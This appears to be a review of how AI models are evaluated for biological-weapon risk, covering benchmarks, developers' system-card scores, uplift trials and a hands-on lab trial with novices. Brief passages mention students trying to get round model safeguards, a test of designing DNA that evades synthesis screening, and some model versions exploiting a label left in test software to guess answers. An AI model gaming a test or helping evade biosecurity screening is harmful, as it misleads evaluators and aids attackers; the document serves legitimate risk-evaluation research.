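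The prompts have no official answers, so anyone who obtained them would learn less than from a test with an answer key. Ackerman and colleagues also withheld the name of the model they tested. But the design is much less convenient than a test with a key, because experts have to grade every new model's responses. The pilot showed that the procedure works in practice, but not whether a model rated more dangerous would actually help an attacker more, since nobody attempted a task with the model's help.

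A second model could in principle do the grading. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tried this on step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. The instructions were relevant, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a more rigorous study of the grader's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions. The marking scheme was difficult to write, partly because the steps' order matters as well as their content.

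### Models that operate other tools

All these tests measure how well a model answers questions. Models have since become able to act as agents, which run software and carry out a series of steps themselves. In biology, they can operate specialised programs that predict how a protein will behave or design a new one. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that agents may increasingly coordinate several such tools across a whole project. These programs normally require expertise, so an agent that could run them would remove one of the barriers biosecurity specialists have relied on.

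In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models at RAND. They first asked the models which tool suited a given purpose, and many scored around 80%, whether or not they were given options. All seven did worse when they had to make the same kind of choice within a realistic design project, even after allowing for refusals.

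The models then had to operate two tools, one that makes predictions about viral proteins and one that designs proteins. This meant navigating the software, working out what inputs it required and running basic operations. Most models could do this some of the time, but few did it consistently, and success depended on the protein. Failures often came from mishandling data or losing track of the task when working unsupervised.

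Lee and colleagues also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail helped on some tasks but not on others, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. The extra detail probably did not address the mistakes the models were making. Knowing more virology would do little to fix a badly formatted file, for example. In expert red-teaming, by contrast, knowledgeable users generally got more out of a model.

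The tasks were deliberately simple and came from the beginning of a project, and Lee and colleagues call for more targeted tests of design ability. Refusals and content filters also stopped many of the leading commercial models, especially on tasks with viral proteins. The results for those models may therefore understate what they could do without safeguards.

Refusals also limited SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, before the model's release. On SecureBio's own set of three agent tasks, GPT-5.5 outperformed the median expert but not the best rival models. On a longer set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

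### Scores in late 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests of whether a model could help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. For three of the tests, it sets the bar at about the 80th percentile of the experts who took them. For the fourth, a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, the bar is the score experts would get by answering each question with their most common response.

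| Test | Expert bar | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple-choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about 52 procedures that scientists had used themselves and had either substantially altered or never published, so a model cannot have memorised those procedures from the internet. OpenAI built the tacit knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, and it is also unpublished.

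The last column matters because Astra is trained to refuse some questions it could answer. On the tacit knowledge test, the two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, 16 refusals or partial refusals, and 6 mistakes. The 80% bar required 48 correct answers, so the model would have passed if it could have answered at least 10 of those 16 questions correctly. OpenAI assumes it could have answered all 16. This is a sensible precaution, but it means an increase in the adjusted score may reflect more refusals instead of greater ability.

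Astra passed three of the four bars on that basis. It missed the bar for ProtocolQA, which ought to be easier than TroubleshootingBench because it uses well-known procedures with glaring errors. The bars were set by 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, and the scientists scored much higher on ProtocolQA. Astra's scores on the two tests differed less than theirs did.

Anthropic reported a score of 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test for Claude Mythos 5.1, also in September 2026. It treats any score at or above the experts' average of 22.1% as notable, a lower threshold than OpenAI's for the same test. Anthropic had recently updated the software that ran its version of the test, which reversed the order of two other models. The earlier Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version and 59% on the new one, while Claude Opus 5 scored 59% on the old version and 55% on the new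 one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful.

Mythos 5.1 also passed Anthropic's 80% threshold on two long virology planning tasks, scoring 81% and 87%. Another test measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only 1 of 10 targets. Anthropic plans to drop this test. Its automatic marking can fail a workable design and pass one that would do nothing in a cell, so neither a good nor a bad score means much.

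### Why high scores say less than low ones

In early 2024 a developer could take some reassurance from a model scoring below the experts, because a model that could not solve the problems on which virologists expect beginners to get stuck was unlikely to guide a beginner through them. But in March 2025 Anthropic wrote that Claude had gone from below the expert baseline on the virology test to comfortably above it within a year.

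A low score is better evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help a novice attacker. A model that could do so would beat the experts 95% of the time, and one that could not would still beat them 60% of the time, because a benchmark leaves out much of what an attack requires. Scoring below the experts would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 3%, while beating them would raise it only to about 28%.

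The virology test leaves out a lot. It supplies a clear description of the failed experiment, often with a useful image, whereas a novice may not know which details to mention or what to photograph. SecureBio argues that tutorials and patient chatbots can get a beginner to the difficult point, and that the test covers what happens next. That is plausible, but the test does not check it, and novices who use a model on these same questions may do worse than the model alone. The test also does not require anyone to carry out the advice. SecureBio says the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, because the techniques in it are standard and researchers use them every day for good purposes.

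*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews several hundred papers to examine what evaluations of AI models measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biological defence, draws on benchmarks, trials with people, studies of DNA screening and developers' safety policies. Estimating risk from a benchmark score requires knowing who would use the model, which steps already hold them back and whether they could act on a correct answer, and testing a model alone provides none of this information.

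Benchmarks also lose value as models improve. This is called saturation, which usually means that nearly every model gets nearly every question right. *LifeSciBench* describes one computational biology benchmark as mostly saturated. The virology test is not saturated in this sense, since the leading models still miss about two questions in five. But higher scores can no longer show whether a model has caught up with specialists, because GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's tests and beat every expert who had taken the virology test.

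Models have also outscored experts on SecureBio's other question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on molecular biology and 64.7% on the pathogens that a panel considered most worrying, outperforming every expert on both. On a third set, 96 questions about knowledge that only a handful of people in the world possess, it scored 53.2% and outperformed everyone except one person who had answered only two questions.

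Individual questions can still distinguish between models after the total score no longer does. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the test-taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. For example, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly 95% and 98% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect. On a question of difficulty 3.5, they would succeed 38% and 62% of the time.

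Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks no longer separated the models, but a group of hard ones still did. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real risks. Because the easy questions were saturated, a developer that looked only at overall scores might have missed this progress.

### Replacing expert opinion with measurements

If models outperform the experts who write the answer key, evaluators need another source of correct answers. OpenAI now uses unpublished results from laboratory experiments. Its newest tests concern a higher capability threshold, at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. In one, the model is given data on the behavior of about half of 411 altered versions of a human protein and has to predict how the others behaved. In another, it has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will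 evolve. Astra scored below the level OpenAI had set on all four tests of this kind.

Although the measurements don't depend on anyone's opinion, the thresholds for judging them still do. OpenAI set these thresholds partly through a survey of 14 outside experts and calls them preliminary. To keep the experiments safe, the tasks are also stand-ins for the dangerous design work that OpenAI worries about, so a model could be poor at predicting one protein and still be good at something more harmful.

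Even a test with measured answers can be flawed. OpenAI has retired one in which a model received five proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct each time. The model was not supposed to have this information, but some versions inferred it from a label left in the test software, which raised the odds of a correct blind guess from 1 in 32 to 1 in 5.

Comparisons with people can also be unfair if the people have more resources than the model. Anthropic uses an RNA design task that 57 skilled people have also attempted, each with two to three hours. MCNAIR estimates that these people had between 2 and 10 times the resources that Anthropic allowed Mythos 5.1, measured by the cost of their time and the model's computing. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, so a low score under a tight budget may be only weak evidence that a model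 lacks the ability.

### A cheap early warning

MCNAIR nevertheless wants more automated tests. Expert exercises are slow, and developers may have less time for them as new models arrive faster. Powerful models also create risks inside a company before release, when a panel of outside experts may not have seen them. MCNAIR was concerned that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated test for its higher biological threshold since May 2026.

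Developers can run a benchmark on versions of a model for which nobody would convene an expert panel. Anthropic generally tests several versions during training, and sometimes skips slower work, such as uplift trials, for models that are not at the frontier. A low score on a weaker model can justify skipping that work, provided the model was not refusing questions or given too few resources to answer them. Developers can also use a sudden improvement on the hardest questions to decide what their experts should examine next.

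OpenAI treats Astra as capable of meaningfully helping novices because the model scored above the threshold on three of four older tests, and it keeps the corresponding safeguards in place. It is considering retiring two of those three tests, and says laboratory studies with people could still change its conclusion.

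## Controlled trials of planning and computer-based tasks

A benchmark measures how well a model answers experts' questions, but an attacker would have to think of the questions, decide which answers to believe and turn them into a plan. In an uplift trial, one group does that work with a model and a control group does it without one. In most trials so far, participants have worked on paper or on a computer, writing plans, answering questions or running software.

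### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as complete novices, students with some biology, or scientists with doctorates. The researchers randomly assign each person to a control group with internet access or to a group with both internet access and a model, and give both groups the same task. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads talent and experience about evenly between them, so the researchers can attribute a difference in average scores to the model.

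Keeping the control group free of AI has become harder because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results. Anthropic measures uplift against what people could do with 2023 tools, when models were much weaker.

Specialists then grade the work, ideally without knowing who had a model, because a grader who expects the model to help may score its users more generously. The participants cannot be blinded, because they know whether they have a model.

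The researchers also have to decide whether to leave on the safeguards that make the model refuse some requests. Leaving them on lets the researchers measure the help that an ordinary user of the released product would get. Testing without them reveals more about the model's underlying ability, which matters if somebody gets past them. Usually only the developer can supply a version without safeguards.

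Trials also differ in how much of an attack they cover. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) recommends that researchers specify the threat pathway before a trial begins. In its study, people without specialist knowledge played attackers based on real types, and every scenario involved at least 100 casualties. A trial that covered fewer stages or smaller attacks could give quite different figures for the same model.

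### RAND's trial of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the first published trial of this kind, which RAND ran with Gryphon Scientific. Forty-five researchers played malicious groups in teams of three, and twelve of these teams formed the main comparison. RAND wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two models from the summer of 2023. Every team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

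Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed them and then graded them again. Mouton and colleagues do not mention blinding the graders. They combined the biological and operational grades into a viability score by taking the square root of their product, so that a high grade in one area could not fully make up for a low grade in the other. For example, a plan with grades of 5 and 1 scores 2.2, while a plan with two 3s scores 3.

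Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance nearly two-thirds of the time (p = 0.64). RAND judged none of the plans satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of that summer. They also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. The scores alone are less conclusive, because a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published scores runs from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. RAND estimated that the trial could detect a difference of about one point.

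Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model. RAND added two teams whose members had little experience of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model. Another added team, whose members were skilled at using language models, scored highest of all at 5.24. Mouton and colleagues attribute this mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers. The score may also be too high, because only four experts graded the plan and they did so without the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

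### The conflicting account of the RAND result

In December 2023, before RAND published its results, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better". The scientific side did not differ significantly. He called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams.

In RAND's final scores, teams using one of the two models also did better than the internet-only teams, averaging 3.94 for operational feasibility against 3.06. They scored higher in three scenarios and the same in the fourth. But the p-value for the difference was 0.14, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Comparing teams within each scenario, to account for differences in difficulty, only lowered it to about 0.10. Teams using the other model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams.

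Neither Casagrande nor RAND explains the discrepancy. Casagrande may have seen grades from before the final discussion, or an analysis of one model only, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. The comparison had four teams on each side, so a different grade for one or two plans could have changed the result.

### OpenAI's trial of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks, one for each stage from the first idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into a usable plan. Graders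 scored the answers blind.

On a 10-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than the experts without it. The differences for students were 0.25 and 0.41 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. The higher completeness scores may partly reflect writing habits, because models produce long answers while people do not always write down everything they find.

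The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant after OpenAI applied a standard correction for multiple tests, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The correction limits false positives. If a model has no effect, ten independent tests at the uncorrected 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

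As OpenAI itself notes, missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm in a test meant to warn of danger. The correction may therefore be better suited to drug trials, where approving a useless drug is a serious mistake. OpenAI was also unsure how large a gain would matter. It treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a possible sign of danger and found that more people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

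OpenAI's comparison of experts and students does not establish that experts gain more from a model. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version. The students were also unusually well educated for their group, with a median age of 25. OpenAI drew no firm conclusion from the comparison.

### A prediction that went wrong

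Kevin Esvelt, who had helped run the MIT classroom exercise in 2023, later tested whether a model would help biologists foresee a danger that scientists had not yet made public. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025), he asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of releasing mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The participants had not seen the 299-page report on these organisms that Esvelt and other scientists were about to publish.

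Ten of the participants had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the web for an hour, and two had only the web. Those with the model averaged 28.5 out of 100, and those without it averaged 43.5. A control group of two is too small to show that the model lowered scores, since one good searcher could account for the whole gap. Copies of the same model also did the grading.

Esvelt got more out of the model than the participants did when he questioned it himself. He knew what the report said but tried not to give anything away, and the model's summary of the conversation scored 80.2. A smaller Claude model scored 5. The participants had mostly accepted the model's first claims, some of which were wrong, whereas Esvelt kept asking it to reconsider. He admits he may have given hints without meaning to. He proposes using the difference between his results and the participants' as an early warning, because if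 a model can explain an unpublished danger to somebody who already knows about it, a later model may be able to explain it to somebody who doesn't.

### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic made uplift trials a regular part of its testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial of Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, so its list evidently left out the GPT-4 study.

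Anthropic reported that people using Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. The gain is usually reported as 2.53-fold. The trial was part of the evidence that led the company to release the model with stronger protections.

Anthropic contrasts this with RAND's result and points to how much models had improved since 2023. That improvement was large, but the trials also differed in other ways. RAND's teams had seven weeks, colleagues to consult and models that could refuse, while Anthropic's participants had two days and a model that did not refuse. With less time, an internet-only group may do worse, which leaves more room for a model to help.

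For later models, Anthropic set a different task, giving biologists with doctorates 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for a difficult piece of virology that other scientists had already published. None of the biologists had experience with biological weapons or defence. Graders used a 96-point rubric and counted up to 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

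In the trial for Claude Opus 4.5, 10 people worked with the model and 11 worked without it. Those with the model made an average of 5.6 critical errors, and their scores are usually reported as a 1.97-fold gain. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, 12 people with that model averaged 4.3 critical errors and 10 people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The control group had only 6 people. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group did significantly better than the control group, but the group missed the threshold Anthropic had set for a notable result, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical errors, and nobody wrote a complete procedure.

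Participants who used Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those who used the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four, and the groups were made up of different people. With about ten people in each group, such differences can easily outweigh a modest improvement in the model.

Anthropic also asked ten biologists to devise a catastrophic scenario with Mythos Preview. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control group. Outside experts judged how much the model had helped each participant and whether the plan could work. They found no plan that was both likely to succeed and highly dependent on the model's help. In some cases the model had developed a participant's unworkable idea at length without questioning it.

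### Novices with several models

In the trials by RAND, OpenAI, Esvelt and Anthropic, each participant had at most one model, but a real user could ask several and compare their answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to a range of models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later part of the study, Claude Opus 4. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

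The study used two designs. Ten people from fields such as English, psychology and film answered the shorter questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, worked on the coding and longer tasks. Each usually did one task, either with models or without.

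Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Novices without models were right about 5% of the time. Multiplying their odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, so novices with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

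Of these trials, this one still provides the clearest evidence of uplift. The novices did better with models on seven of the eight benchmarks, and outscored the experts on three of the four that had expert baselines. On SecureBio's virology test they scored 27.7%, compared with about 22% for virologists. But the novices had up to an hour and a half for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

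The exception was a long virology task, on which the control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models had less to add because participants mainly had to read the paper instead of searching for information. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result may not mean much. In their analysis of what participants wrote, people with models corrected major mistakes more often, which suggests another source of uplift. The size of that effect is very uncertain, between 6 and 67 percentage points.

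### Ratios and differences

The average scores often quoted for the Mythos Preview trial are 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, which is a 1.7-fold gain or a gain of 27 percentage points. The ratio depends much more on how low the control group's score is. A perfect score would be a 2.7-fold gain over a control score of 0.37, but a 20-fold gain over a control score of 0.05.

| Task | Without a model | With a model | Ratio | Gain in points |
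|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Virology procedure, Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 37% | 64% | 1.7 | 27 |

The virology test has by far the largest ratio but the smallest gain in points. A ratio shrinks when the control group scores higher, even if the model adds just as many points. The task in Anthropic's trials also changed after the first one, so the drop in the headline ratios across the three trials, from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.7, does not necessarily mean that newer models help people less.

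The figure of 0.37 is uncertain. *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card, gives a control group's average of 0.27 as the lowest in the company's chart. The chart covers two control groups, one from the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, so 0.37 and 0.27 may belong to different groups. If 0.27 were the right comparison for Mythos Preview, the gain would be 2.4-fold, or 37 points.

None of these numbers measures a change in the chance that an attack succeeds. The best procedure anyone wrote with Mythos Preview contained two critical errors, and one is enough to make a procedure fail. Every procedure, whether written with the model or without it, would have failed if followed exactly, so the average score could rise by 27 points while the chance of success stayed at zero.

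The gain could still matter, because people who try a procedure can find and correct their mistakes, and a procedure with fewer errors needs fewer corrections. How much it matters depends on how easy the remaining errors are to find. One unnoticed error can stop a project for good, while several obvious ones may delay it by only a few days.

### Why a model alone can beat the person using it

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models did much better than novices without them, but often worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Anthropic saw a smaller difference when Mythos Preview wrote the virology procedure by itself, using additional software tools. Its five attempts averaged 4.0 critical errors, compared with 4.3 for the people who used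 the model.

One reason is that a novice who doubts a model's answer has no better answer to replace it with. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly and a novice working alone answers 5% correctly. The novice has fairly good judgement, rejecting 40% of the model's wrong answers but only 10% of its right ones. The right answers the novice keeps give a score of 45%. The novice replaces the rejected answers, a quarter of the total, with guesses that are right 5% of the time, which adds about one point. The final score is about 46%, lower than the 50% the novice would have got by copying every answer.

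Zhang and colleagues found that most participants tried to check what the models told them, and that about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants also judged their own work poorly. Those with access to models were right about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the novices, because the researchers picked the best model after seeing all the scores, while a novice has to choose without knowing which model will do best. On a test about human pathogens, the novices scored 41.3%, almost the same as the average model's 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many fields, the novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so a novice and a model working together can also do better than either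 would alone.

A trial with people therefore measures both the models and the participants' skill in using them. That skill can improve after the trial, even if the model stays the same. In 2023, Casagrande suggested that RAND's researchers had not known how to get the most out of their models and might not have used them when they should have. Evaluators who test only inexperienced users may underestimate what the same people could do after a few months of practice.

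### What refusals do to a result

Refusals make a finding of no uplift hard to interpret. One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it did ordinary searches instead, and they scored close to the internet-only teams. This is reasonable evidence that the safeguards slowed people down in 2023, but weak evidence for RAND's broader claim about the models' capabilities, because the teams could not get much of the information that model could have provided.

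Students in OpenAI's trial had a similar problem. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent considerable time trying to get round the safeguards. The students' smaller gain may be due to this lost time, their weaker knowledge of biology or chance.

Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own trial, that current safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, because almost 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. But they measured difficulty only indirectly, using a language model and other software to analyse what participants had written, so somebody who met a refusal and did not mention it would count as having had no trouble. Many of the questions also concerned techniques that biologists use every day, which developers want their models to help with, whereas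 a trial of safeguards would need requests that a model ought to refuse.

### Small groups and untested plans

Only the trials by OpenAI and by Zhang and colleagues had more than 50 participants. By the standard formula, a trial with 10 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average, so this would be a very large effect. The same chance of detection requires an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations with 25 people in each group, as in OpenAI's two comparisons, and about 0.5 with 64 people in each group.

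Small trials that find a significant effect also tend to exaggerate its size, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small trial. Anthropic's positive results may be somewhat inflated for this reason, although several trials that find an effect in the same direction are more convincing than one.

Larger trials are expensive, and each additional participant is another person who has spent hours learning about biological weapons. OpenAI limited its sample for this reason, checked everyone for criminal records and monitored the experts' screens. It also worried that the number of people exposed would grow if other developers ran similar trials. Biosecurity specialists therefore have reason to want fewer participants and repetitions than a statistician would normally ask for. MCNAIR nevertheless urges Anthropic to expand the evaluations that involve people.

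However large, a trial of this kind produces only a written document. Graders can recognise errors they know about, but they may miss a step that looks right and fails in practice, or mark down an unusual one that would have worked. Participants never find out which of their steps fail, so they cannot ask the model how to fix a failed experiment. The trial therefore does not test whether a novice has the manual skill to do the work, which might be what stops them, or how well the model helps with troubleshooting, where it might be most useful. Researchers can observe these only when participants do the work in a laboratory. Anthropic cautions that a significant gap would remain between writing a procedure that earns full marks and carrying it out, because the work is difficult even for experts.

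## Trials in the laboratory

Hands-on trials can show whether a model makes up for a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge. By early 2025, models were overtaking experts on benchmarks and developers needed to know whether this was so, but there was little public evidence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier hands-on studies as rare, and as very small (ten people or fewer), short, or both. The trial it reports is the largest published so far.

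### A trial with 153 beginners

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. All of them had four hours of training in how to use a language model before Active Site randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

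The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours. Participants worked alone, using harmless and unrelated materials, on five tasks that call on the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were handling small volumes of liquid accurately and measuring RNA. Staff set the goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to find a method, learn the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

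Hong and colleagues borrowed several precautions from drug trials. They pre-registered the study, recording their main outcome and hypothesis before participants began, so they could not later pick whichever outcome looked best. They also hid each participant's group from the scientists who assessed the work. Couriers collected samples under coded names and mixed the two groups' samples together. After the trial, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in virus production because they had supplied too little material for the original one. They did this before learning who belonged to which group, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

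| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Liquid handling | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the result for the core tasks fell well short of what forecasters had predicted.

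### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, four of the 77 with models and five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, where 1 would mean no difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

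The trial was inconclusive mainly because the work was much harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. For DNA assembly alone, they had assumed 58.5% of the control group would succeed, but about 18% did.

The chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size is its statistical power. Suppose the true success rates are *p*₁ without models and *p*₂ with them. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

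*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had. If 20% of the control group could finish, about 80 per group would be enough. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only whether models help and so needs fewer people. Even so, they calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

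After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. It suggests that models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the analysis's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. Because the analysis was added after the results were seen, it deserves less weight than the pre-registered comparison.

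If a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to each of three tasks, the chance of finishing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The results for the full sequence show no sign of such an increase, although the upper end of their interval is close to 2.9.

The best evidence that models helped comes from cell culture. The difference of 13.5 percentage points in success rates had a one-sided p-value of 0.059, or about 0.1 two-sided. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. About equal numbers had dropped out of each group, but those who remained were no longer a purely random split, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The models probably helped somewhat with this task.

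Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones, so a few persistent people could raise the figures for a whole task. When the researchers analysed how far each person got, the probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

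### How beginners used the models

Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may work better than written advice for teaching sterile technique or what healthy cells look like.

Some models could also examine photographs, but 40% of the participants with access to models apparently never uploaded one. That figure may be too high, because the researchers could not count images sent to Claude. Neither the number of images nor the amount of text exchanged with the models predicted success in cell culture, perhaps because heavy users included both the most skilful people and those who were stuck.

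Reasoning ability was a better predictor. At the end of the trial, 127 participants took a test of non-verbal reasoning. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success in cell culture, and access to models with about 1.8 times the odds. A moderately strong reasoner with only the internet therefore had about the same odds as an average one with the best models of mid-2025.

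Between the second and eighth weeks, people without AI models became more convinced that a model would have helped them, while those with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model users' loss of confidence probably had more to do with the models than with the difficulty of the work.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

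At first the DNA assembly results seemed to support the view that practical skill was the main obstacle. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with models who requested materials got the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task.

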